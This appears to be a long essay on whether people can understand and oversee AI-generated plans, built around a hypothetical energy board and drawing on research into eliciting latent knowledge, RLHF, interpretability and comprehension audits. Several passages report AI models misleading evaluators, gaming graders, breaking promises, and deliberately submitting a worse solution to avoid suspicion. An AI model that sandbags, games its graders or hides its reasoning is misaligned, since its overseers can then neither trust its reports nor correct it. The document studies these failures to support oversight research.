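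The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, turned this into a research problem called *eliciting latent knowledge*. Its standard example is a vault containing a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people look at the camera's picture. A thief might take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. The picture would look right, but the AI's internal state might register the theft. The AI's developers want to train a *reporter*, an addition to the AI that reads this internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

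Two very different reporters could come out of the same training:

- A *direct translator* finds out what the AI believes about the diamond and says it in words.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person looking at the camera's picture would believe, and says that.

The developers can only train the reporter on cases where they know the truth. In all of those, the person looking at the picture is right, so a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only when people are wrong, which is when the developers need the reporter. If the energy board asked whether the new pricing rule could open the relays, a direct translator would say yes. A human simulator would work out that the board expects the relays to stay closed, and would say no.

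ARC invited proposals for training that would always produce the direct translator, and looked for a way each could fail. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses one that rewards reporters whose answers vary with the details of the AI's internal state. The reward is meant to favor a direct translator, which draws on those details, over a human simulator, which can ignore most of them. But a human simulator could also earn the reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. It would work out every situation that a person would think consistent with the camera's picture, then use the numbers to pick one to describe. Its answers would vary enough to earn the reward but reveal nothing about the diamond.

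This argument shows that a reporter could pass the test while misleading people, not that training would produce such a reporter. ARC deliberately considers the worst case. A human simulator may need more computation than an honest reporter if it first works out what is true and then what people would believe, so training that rewards quick computation might favour honesty. But the difference may be small, because an honest reporter must also select which of countless true statements are worth making and how to phrase them.

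Even an honest explanation can fail if people lack the concepts to understand it. *Introduction to inaccessible information* describes a hypothetical patient, Alice, whose cough is caused by nanobots of a kind no human has thought of. A reporter limited to human concepts might answer only that Alice is sick. A better one would add that the cause is something it cannot translate, and that this cause will mislead her doctors and may be the start of a catastrophe. People who heard this answer still wouldn't understand the cause, but they would know that they didn't. Christiano has argued that this lack of understanding may be tolerable as long as people can still learn the consequences that matter to them.

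### Training on human approval

Developers train language models to win human approval using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is then trained to earn high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this training affected people's ability to judge the model's outputs.

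The researchers used two kinds of task. In one, a small language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to test it. For each kind of task, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from before and after the RLHF training, without knowing which were which. They earned more when they judged correctly.

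| Task | Source of the reward in training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | People's judgements of similar answers and arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0 per cent | 65.1 per cent |
| Reading | Votes by users of a public chatbot website | 9.4 points | 46.7 per cent | 70.2 per cent |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6 per cent | 47.9 per cent |

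The models were hardly more correct after the training than before, so most of the extra approval went to wrong answers. The evaluators still put in as much effort. When checking programs, they spent slightly longer on those from the trained model (558 seconds on average, against 540 before the training) and wrote slightly more tests.

The models had learned to pass the checks people actually make. On the reading task, they supported wrong answers with invented statistics or with quotations that fitted only out of context, and they stopped contradicting themselves partway through an argument. On the programming task, they wrote code that was hard to follow, so the evaluators ran only a few simple tests, which the code passed. One such program passed just over a quarter of the full set of tests but every test its evaluator wrote. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3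 per cent of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

Evaluators also recorded how sure they were. After the training, more of them approved wrong answers on the reading task with 100 per cent confidence, a clear case of an unrecognised gap. On the programming task, the increase was mostly at 75 per cent confidence, which suggests that evaluators kept some awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because programmers know how hard it is to be sure that code has no bugs.

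The models were small by 2024 standards, and the evaluators had minutes to judge one program, while a board would have months to judge 2,000 steps. Models trained on whether their answers were correct misled the evaluators far less, which is the most useful result for anyone designing an approval process. The problem came from what the training rewarded, and the researchers could undo much of it because they knew the correct answers.

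### Training for a weaker checker

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also make its reasoning harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model at OpenAI on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only when its final answer was right. As training went on, its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and eventually its working became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. The training did not reward the model for being persuasive or readable.

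The researchers then turned the training into a game. A small model, the *verifier*, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A much larger model, the *prover*, is rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong solutions in its sneaky role. In each later round, a new verifier trains on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, so the prover has to find new ways to convince it.

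The game is designed to achieve two properties that an approval process also needs. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover produces correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. A board that approves every good plan satisfies completeness, but for soundness it would also have to reject the grid plan, even if an AI as capable as the planner had written the explanation to hide the plan's flaw.

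Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and people became better at judging its work, even though its training used only the small verifier. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the untrained model and much more often correct. It still solved fewer problems than the model rewarded only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". An energy board that insisted on a plan it could check might face a similar loss in the form of higher power bills.

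The method worked when the verifier's original training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. At one ten-thousandth, training with the method became unstable and produced a weak prover whose work was hard to follow. The researchers could not rule out poorly chosen training settings, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the prover's work. If so, the method may stop helping people once an AI is far more capable than they are. The method also needs problems with known answers, which exist for school mathematics but not for a national grid reform.

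Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a legible solution from an account of how the model reasoned. A legible solution lets a reader confirm that the answer is right, however the model found it, which is enough for a sum. They suggest that a model could even reason privately in whatever way works best and then write a separate proof for the reader. But no proof can show that the grid plan is a good one, so the board also wants to know what led the AI to it. The board therefore needs a *faithful explanation*, one that reports the considerations that actually produced the plan.

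### Stated reasons and real reasons

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If this text always reflected the model's actual reasoning, an overseer could tell from it whether the AI had chosen an explanation to inform the board or to please it. The text is sometimes very revealing. Anthropic reported that one of its Claude Mythos models gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

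That case appears in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), an Apollo Research and OpenAI study of models that try to satisfy their *grader*, the automated process that scores their outputs. On tests meant to bring out this behaviour, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model wrote about what the grader would reward in 30 to 32 per cent of runs, but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of runs, the model took an action aimed at the grader without writing about what the grader would reward.

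Højmark and colleagues also describe evidence from the internal activity of Anthropic's models. In about 5 per cent of the training episodes sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor reading this activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so the grader was among its reasons for acting whether or not it said so.

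Because a model's stated reasons are unreliable, Højmark and colleagues measured how its behaviour changes with what it believes about its grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and trained another copy on documents with these preferences swapped. They used documents because a capable model that read the grader's preference in its prompt might recognise a test and change its behaviour.

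A supervisor then made both copies promise not to use a certain editing tool, though they could not finish their coding task without it. The researchers ran this experiment on an early and a late version of o3 from the same training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
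|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 per cent | 24 per cent | 16 points |
| Late | 87 per cent | 9 per cent | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could benefit from falsifying a report to a regulator, and in tests with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. As its training continued, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Its behaviour changed much less when the documents set users against the leadership and left out the grader. Later versions were therefore probably not just more suggestible, although the trend was mixed on some of the tasks.

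These versions of o3 came from a run without safety training, so the percentages don't predict how a released model would behave. The dilemma also resembled situations in the documents. But the experiment shows that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks will score well. Højmark and colleagues also count monitors of deployed models as graders, and an energy board that approves or refuses plans could be one too. An AI like the late version of o3 would be honest with the board as long as it believed the board could recognise and reward honesty. It would have little reason to believe this when explaining the relay interaction, which the board does not understand.

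Reading the chain of thought may also become less useful. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If an AI can work out most of a plan internally, its overseers have less of the plan to read, even if what it writes out is faithful.

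### Simplifying the plan for the listener

Even an AI that is trying to inform its overseers has to fit its explanation to what they can follow. In *Explain It as Simple as Possible, but No Simpler*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025) propose a general method for cases where the system can reason through more than its user can. Their program applies a series of simplifying changes to the model of the world it used for planning, then explains the plan in terms of the simplified model. They develop the method in detail for planning problems in which actions have uncertain results, and evaluate it with synthetic experiments and user studies.

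To explain its plan for the grid, the AI might replace thousands of batteries with one average battery per region and calculate in hourly steps instead of one-second steps. A board could then trace how the price affects the batteries and how the batteries lower bills. It could also ask why the AI had rejected another pricing rule and understand the answer. But what the board learned would be true of the simplified grid and not necessarily of the real one.

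But on the simplified grid, the batteries never all respond in the same second, so the frequency never changes abruptly and the relays never open. The board would have understood why the plan is safe on that grid, but not what it would do on the real one. The board could even pass a thorough examination, as long as every question was about the simplified model. This kind of gap is especially hard to recognise because the board would be right to feel that it had followed the reasoning.

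The AI can guard against this by running the plan through both models and comparing the results. If the full model predicts a 30 per cent chance of a blackout and the simplified one predicts no blackout, the AI should restore the second-by-second detail. But it needs a list of the results that have to match, which again depends on knowing what people care about. A simplification that is safe for one question can also mislead on another. For example, a model that works in hours is adequate for explaining bills but useless for explaining relays.

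### Translating the AI's internal activity into words

Overseers could rely less on what the AI chooses to tell them if they could read its internal activity directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that attempts this. It consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the AI under study. The first, *V*, takes a list of numbers *a* recorded inside the AI and writes a description in ordinary language. The second, *R*, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. The two train together to

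make *R*(*V*(*a*)) as close as possible to *a*.

This objective does not include human approval, so the training does not favor descriptions that people like. That removes the pressure Wen and colleagues found in RLHF. But the training also does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or for making sense to people. *R* began as a copy of the AI, so it already has the AI's concepts and may understand a description that is too brief for a person to follow.

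In practice, the descriptions seemed plausible and became more informative as training went on. When Anthropic's researchers examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. A board could ask for similar help with the grid plan. If the AI's internal activity represented the relays opening but its explanation left this out, a translation might reveal the omission. It would not reveal an interaction that the AI itself had missed.

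A detector that catches deliberately planted deception may miss the kind that training produces by accident. Wen and colleagues tested a *probe*, a detector that reads a model's internal activity, on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared. A similar probe had earlier scored 99.3 per cent on that model, on a scale where guessing scores 50. On Wen and colleagues' own RLHF-trained model, which had become misleading through ordinary training, the probe did little better than guessing.

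Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic works on such methods, reports that the team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now uses monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), giving up ambitious reverse-engineering for problems on which it could make measurable progress. Two of the leading groups that might have given overseers a full account of an AI's reasons are therefore now working on something narrower.

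Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a more optimistic essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In the last layer of an early image-recognition network, almost no neurons had an easily recognisable function. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent did. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, an overseer could look up what almost any single part of the AI does, but working out why it chose the grid plan would still mean following how a great many parts act together.

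## Clarifying questions and tests of understanding

The board can question the AI about its explanation, and a good question can bring out something the AI left out, for whatever reason. Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, defend this approach in an article for Warwick Business School. They point out that people cannot inspect each other's brains, and often invent plausible reasons for their own behaviour without realising it. People get along anyway because they test each other's reasons. They ask what would change if an assumption were different, compare today's answer with yesterday's, and object when they conflict. Chater and Myers want people to question AI systems in the same way for as long as they use them.

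The AI can also learn from questions what its listeners have misunderstood. If a board member asks how long the relays take to recharge, the AI can tell that she has confused them with the batteries. It can correct her before she draws further conclusions from the mistake, which a written report cannot do.

Chater and Myers warn that a system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable in important ways. The checks mostly test whether the AI's answers are consistent with each other. True answers are always consistent, so a system can pass by giving a board many true answers while leaving out the one it needs.

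### True answers that miss the flaw

Suppose the board questions the AI about the grid plan for an afternoon, and the AI answers truthfully every time.

The chair asks whether there will be enough power on the coldest winter evening. The AI says yes, with 12 per cent to spare. An engineer asks why the plan changes the relay setting, and the AI explains that the present setting leaves generators exposed to damage when the frequency changes fast. She asks whether the AI has tested the new setting. The AI says it has simulated the forty worst disturbances of the past twenty years, and the relays opened only when they should have. An economist asks what would happen if half the battery owners ignored the new price. The AI replies that bills would fall by less and the grid would be no less secure. The chair asks which problems could add most to the programme's cost. The AI names late delivery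 of the control software, a cyberattack and a shortage of battery cells.

These are sensible questions, but none of them reveals the harmful interaction. The relay test used disturbances from years when the pricing rule did not exist, so it never included thousands of batteries responding at once. The economist was right to ask about a changed assumption, but she asked about fewer batteries, which would make the surge smaller. If she had asked what would happen if every owner responded in the same second, the AI would have told her about the blackout.

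The board could have exposed the flaw by asking what the relays do just after a price change on a night of low demand. But to think of that question, someone must already suspect that the batteries will all respond together, that this will change the frequency, and that the relays react to how fast it changes. Anyone who suspects all this has nearly found the flaw without the AI's help.

Carey (1986), in *Cognitive science and science education*, describes a similar difficulty in classrooms. Students understand a text by relating it to mental frameworks they already have, but a science lesson is meant to give them new ones. A student who lacks a framework will also struggle to ask about it, and may not notice that anything is missing. *The Flatland Fallacy* compares people who are satisfied with simple explanations to the square in Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland*, who lives in two dimensions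 and believes there are no others.

The board can partly get around this by asking questions that don't depend on knowing what is wrong. In a hazard and operability study, for example, chemical engineers take each flow in a plant and ask what would happen if there were more of it, less of it or none, or if it came too early or too late. The board could also ask the AI to list every pair of steps whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. An AI that had foreseen the relay problem would have to include it. The list might contain thousands of harmless pairs, because most things on a grid affect each other, and the board would then depend on how the AI ranked them. Even so, this request would be more useful than the afternoon of questions described above.

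### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to stop asking questions when they feel that they understand. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how far anyone can trust that feeling in experiments published in 2002, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes step by step:

1. Participants learned to rate understanding on a 7-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
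2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. For four of these, they wrote out how the thing works as a chain of causes.
4. They answered a question that requires knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. They overestimated it more for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Effect of asking questions and providing knowledge on attitudes toward organic foods* quotes them as saying that people feel they understand things with "far greater precision, coherence, and depth than they really do". They thought the illusion persists because people seldom have to explain how anything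 works, and so seldom discover that they can't.

This is bad news for the energy board, because it needs to understand a mechanism. Other researchers have found the illusion in experts as well as novices, and Keil (2010) notes in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* a growing view that professional scientists may not be so different from everyone else.

One likely cause is that people confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it works. In two experiments, *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* found that people rated their understanding lower when prompted to think about mechanisms. A board member who knows that a relay protects power stations may feel that she understands relays, even if she never learned that they respond to how fast the frequency changes, and this response is what causes the blackout.

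Kling's *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* quotes the summary of a study by Philip Fernbach and three colleagues, who asked people about public policies. Participants who had to explain in detail how a policy would work became less sure that they understood it, and their opinions became more moderate. Listing their reasons for supporting or opposing the policy had no such effect. Boards usually ask their members for reasons, so each member of the energy board could argue eloquently for the plan without noticing that she cannot say how it works.

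People can also overestimate their own understanding when they know that someone else understands. *You Understand, So I Understand*, a study of expert testimony, found that participants rated their understanding of scientific information at 3.11 on average when told that scientists understood it, and at 2.70 when told that scientists did not. The effect is modest, but a board questioning an AI that evidently knows the plan better than any person does may mistake some of the AI's knowledge for its own.

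### Do explanations make people rely on AI too much?

*Overreliance* means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two main ways to reduce it. One is to make people consider the evidence for themselves. The other is to help them understand the AI and its reliability, by giving them explanations or telling them how certain the AI is. Explaining an AI's plan is an example of the second approach, which has a mixed record.

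Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and let them see answers from a fictitious AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared these answers with real chatbots so that they could separately control whether an answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it linked to sources.

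| Feature added to Theta's answer | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Links to sources | Rose, but by less than with an explanation | Fell |

With either feature, people were more confident in their final answer and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. This is a problem for any process that relies on questions to make up for a poor explanation, because the explanation discourages people from asking them.

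People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or there was none. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. Better AI systems will probably contradict themselves less often, and the models that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval had already learned to avoid contradictions.

Other studies have found similar gaps between confidence and ability. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes work by Michael Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI after reading its explanations, then did poorly at predicting its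 decisions in new cases. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people's problem-solving over three rounds. Participants got at least 90 per cent of simple problems right but no more than half of the complex ones, on which their confidence in their ability to verify an answer was 32.2 percentage points higher than their performance justified.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), however, reviews research in which easily understood explanations reduced overreliance. The researchers who did that work think people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they could gain from it. A line drawn through a maze is a good explanation because anyone can see at a glance whether it crosses a wall. Without the line, people would have to solve the maze themselves to check an answer, so they may just accept it.

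These results are compatible if explanations help mainly when they make errors easy to find. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), an analysis of AI in university mathematics, makes a similar distinction. Some answers can be checked quickly, so overseeing the AI takes less work than solving the problem. For others, the checker needs all the competence required to solve the problem. The grid plan contains both kinds of claim. The board can quickly check that the budget adds up, but not that 2,000 steps do not interfere with each other.

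### An AI that looks for the gap

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* reports an exception to the discouraging results. When an explanation made it easy for people to see how the AI's reasoning differed from their own, it improved their judgement of what they knew and of when to leave a task to the AI.

Yudkowsky's "Do What You Know I Understood" applies the same idea to differences between the AI's forecasts and the board's. In the notation of the accuracy rule, where *p*(*q*) and *b*(*q*) are the AI's and the board's probabilities for an event and *w*(*q*) is its importance, the AI could raise a flag whenever

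*w*(*q*) · |*p*(*q*) − *b*(*q*)| > *t*,

where *t* is a threshold the board has chosen. After the summary of savings, for example, the AI would flag the 29-point difference over the blackout.

The flag helps even if the board cannot follow the explanation that comes with it. The board would still learn that it or the AI was wrong about something important, which it had not realised before.

The AI needs to find out what the board expects. The board could write down its forecasts before it hears the AI's, but this covers only the events somebody thought to list. To cover other events, the AI could try to predict the board's forecasts from a model of how people think. Arbital warns that an AI with an accurate model of its users' psychology would be closer to being able to deceive them if something else had gone wrong with it. The risk might be smaller if the AI used this model only to flag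 possible problems, and a separate process produced the plans.

The board also has to choose the threshold. If it is too low, the AI will raise hundreds of flags and the board will start to ignore them, but if it is too high, the AI will stay silent about disagreements that matter. At any threshold, the AI cannot flag a danger it has not foreseen.

### When checks almost always pass

As an AI gets better at modelling what people want, people need fewer rounds of questions before they accept its plans. This saves time, but it also leads to what Arbital calls the "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", where users stop checking carefully.

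A good record is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If one in a hundred of an AI's plans is harmful, a board still has about a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing fifty sound plans in a row. That failure rate is a million times the one in a hundred million that Arbital suggests safety might require. To be 95 per cent confident of the lower rate from the record alone, the board would have to see about 300 million sound plans in a row.

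*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) describes a user who skips an AI's explanations because "It usually gets things right, so why bother?" Someone who has used an assistant for several weeks may also skip its explanations because they believe they already know how it thinks.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that making the AI more accurate does not solve this problem. People who rarely meet a failure get little practice at handling it, and nobody notices their skills declining because the AI makes up for the loss on ordinary days. They discover it when something goes wrong and they have to work out which assumption failed.

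One remedy is to plant errors on purpose. Lin and colleagues suggest asking programmers to diagnose planted bugs and doctors to review patient charts with deliberate errors. A ministry could likewise occasionally give its board a flawed plan, after making sure nobody could carry it out. This would keep the board alert and show how often it approves flawed plans, though only for the kinds of flaw the ministry knows how to plant.

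### Testing the overseers

Since people misjudge their own understanding, an approval process could include a *comprehension test*, in which overseers must show without help that they understand a plan. They might explain the plan in their own words, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did with zips, or predict what it will do in a new case.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of prediction test for AI systems. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output, and predicts what it would be if the input changed. An examiner could use the second test on the grid plan by telling the board that the grid coped when a large power station failed at six in the evening, then asking what would happen if the same station failed at three in the morning.

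A board that predicts correctly may have known the answer already. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) addresses this with a two-phase test of whether people predict a model's behaviour better after reading its explanations. Human tests are slow, so some researchers now use language models instead of people. But these models can sometimes predict the right answer without using the explanation, and their success would not show that the board had understood anything.

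These tests measure understanding but do not settle how much is enough. Lin and colleagues propose a minimum, which they call the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*. It is the least understanding that a person in a given job needs in order to do three things:

- *verification*: find unsupported steps and contradictions that fluent writing hides;
- *reconstruction*: rebuild the causes, assumptions and trade-offs behind a result under time pressure, without the AI's summary;
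- *boundary awareness*: notice when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stop the process.

Strength in one of these cannot make up for weakness in another. The board's engineer could be excellent at finding contradictions and still fall below the threshold if she could not tell when to halt the plan. Lin and colleagues want people to take the tests without AI assistance, because the AI may be unavailable or in dispute when the overseers have to act. They do not expect people to do the whole job by hand. For example, a doctor could rely on AI for diagnosis but would still have to know how to list possible diagnoses and when to call for help.

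*Position* is an argument and contains no experiment. It gives no figure for the threshold, which each profession would have to set for itself, and no measurements to support its claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly below a certain level. Its practical advice does not depend on that claim. When people cannot reach the threshold, Lin and colleagues recommend that the organisation change how those people work with the AI, narrow their role, or give the responsibility to someone who can reach it.

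In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that each decision-maker write a "Personal Understanding Statement". In it, decision-makers must show that they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise four things: the argument that the system is safe, the system in its setting, the decision, and how they have framed that decision. They must also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. That list is the most useful part for the energy board because it makes members look for gaps they would otherwise not mention.

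In this method, people also identify the simplifications in a safety argument and ask whether they are true enough for the decision. This could lead them to question the hourly model of the grid, which hid the relay problem. Barrett and colleagues wrote tests for all five abilities, but no decision-maker has yet taken them.

### Audits that can stop a release

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose tests of understanding that carry consequences. They focus on AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code and people may approve work they have not understood. They expect the volume of this work to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

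In a *comprehension audit*, an independent auditor chooses a piece of work, studies it without telling the people responsible, then calls them to a meeting at short notice. The meeting might last up to ninety minutes. The staff may use software to find and display their work, but they may not use AI to analyse it or to answer questions. The depth of understanding they must show depends on the subject:

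| Tier | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and the process that produced it |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited understanding | The inner workings of AI models and the root causes of their behaviour |

At least one person in the group must be able to answer for each important aspect. The auditor then gives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the work until the staff have dealt with the failure and an auditor has confirmed that they have. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases.

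The auditors cannot examine everything, so they check a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the company's work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits catch at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance, but if only one piece in twenty would fail, the auditors need 90 for the same chance. Sampling is therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but poor at finding a single disastrous gap.

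A fictional case, which Bodkin and colleagues drafted with Claude Fable, shows why the auditor has to ask follow-up questions. A team has built a program that tests many versions of an AI model and automatically promotes the best one. The team leader describes the design well. When the auditor asks what happens to a test run that stops early, the leader says that the program excludes it. The auditor asks to see where the code does this. A colleague finds that the program actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win on tests it never took. Until the auditor asked to see the code, the leader didn't know that he had misunderstood this part of the program. The team fails the audit, although colleagues had reviewed every change on time and all the automatic checks had passed.

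Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that people are paying less attention to code. They studied 2,135 public software projects from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the nine months from October 2025. The median regular contributor submitted 183 per cent more code by the end. For changes with no detectable use of AI, the share that another person reviewed stayed at about 80 per cent. But reviewers' comments fell from about 4.0 per thousand lines of code to about 1.8, and the rate was about 1.4 for changes with detectable AI use. Among accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, the share with any human review fell from roughly half to under 30 per cent.

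In most cases the formal review step remained, but reviewers appeared to put less effort into it. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer can understand code without commenting on it. It is also unclear why comments fell on apparently human-written code, though some of that code probably came from AI that the researchers could not detect. One Anthropic employee they quote recognised a gap in their own understanding only after something had gone wrong, describing days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

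No AI company has yet tried these audits. The researchers estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. That is a small commitment for a leading AI company, but it would limit how widely the audits could be used.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. Bodkin and colleagues note that it also requires companies to design these systems so that overseers can understand what the systems can and cannot do, but does not specify how much understanding is enough. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that rubber-stamping an AI's outputs is not effective oversight, because an overseer needs the preparation and practical ability to monitor the system and intervene.

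The article is about understanding the AI system rather than a particular plan. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) similarly distinguishes understanding how an AI produces its outputs from understanding what those outputs describe. The energy board could know the AI's strengths and weaknesses thoroughly, and have full power to stop it, without knowing what the pricing rule does to the relays.

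### How a board could pass and still be wrong

A test can cover only a small part of a large plan. If an examiner picked 100 of the grid plan's 1,999,000 pairs of steps at random, the chance of including the harmful pair would be about one in 20,000. An examiner who knew where to look would do much better, but would already know about the flaw and could tell the board without a test.

The examiner also has to understand the plan well enough to mark the answers. Bodkin and colleagues require auditors to have an expert's technical qualifications and to base their judgement on their own understanding. This works for code that people could understand if they took the time. If nobody understood the plan, the board would have to let an AI set the questions and mark the answers, and the AI might ask only about the simplified grid it had explained.

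People can also pass when their work is unsound. In a second fictional case from Bodkin and colleagues, an engineer gets a strange result, repeats the test on another machine and keeps only the second result. When questioned, he admits that he cannot justify discarding the first. He passes because he can explain what he did and recognises its weakness. The audit treats his mistake as poor scientific judgement, which leads to recommendations but no penalty. The lowest tier also excuses staff from explaining why an AI model behaves as it does. An energy board under the same rules could pass without knowing whether the AI's stated reasons for the plan were its real ones.

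The rule that each aspect must have one person who can answer for it is reasonable for a large project, but it can miss the kind of flaw found in the grid plan. The board's economist could answer every question about the pricing rule, and its engineer every question about the relays. The board would then pass the test on both subjects even though neither person knew how the two steps interact.

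## Consulting experts

Most of the board's members are laypeople in most of the plan's eight fields, so the ministry sends each part to a specialist, who knows more of the relevant facts and concepts. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) gives an example from AI research. Researchers trained a small neural network to do modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock face, and then worked out how it got its answers. The network used Fourier analysis, which nobody had taught it, to turn addition into rotation around a circle. The researchers could recognize this only because they already knew Fourier analysis. A layperson would have seen columns of numbers and might not have suspected that they contained a method.

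Experts may also notice that something is beyond them when a layperson would not. In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a theorem about quantum computing but could not prove a stronger version. An OpenAI model later did. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct but says he will need time to digest it. He can also say where his understanding ends. The proof starts where his own paper stopped, then uses techniques that he associates with operator theorists and functional analysts. A report like this would be very useful to an energy board, which could see from it which step needs another specialist.

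Consulting experts has limits because experts also overrate their understanding of how things work, and outside their own field they are laypeople. A specialist in energy law is no more likely than the chair to notice that she has misunderstood a relay.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

Suppose the AI has wrongly assumed that battery owners will respond to a new price at different times over about a minute. An outside engineer warns the board that they will all respond within a second, and that this could open the relays. The AI disagrees. Nobody on the board can settle the question, so the members have to decide whom to believe.

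The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), called this the novice/2-expert problem. He assumed that a lack of time, money or ability prevents the novice from becoming an expert before the decision is due. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson does not have the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that people can lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have reasons of their own for thinking that the expert's are good. He listed five sources of evidence for this:

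- the arguments the rivals give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
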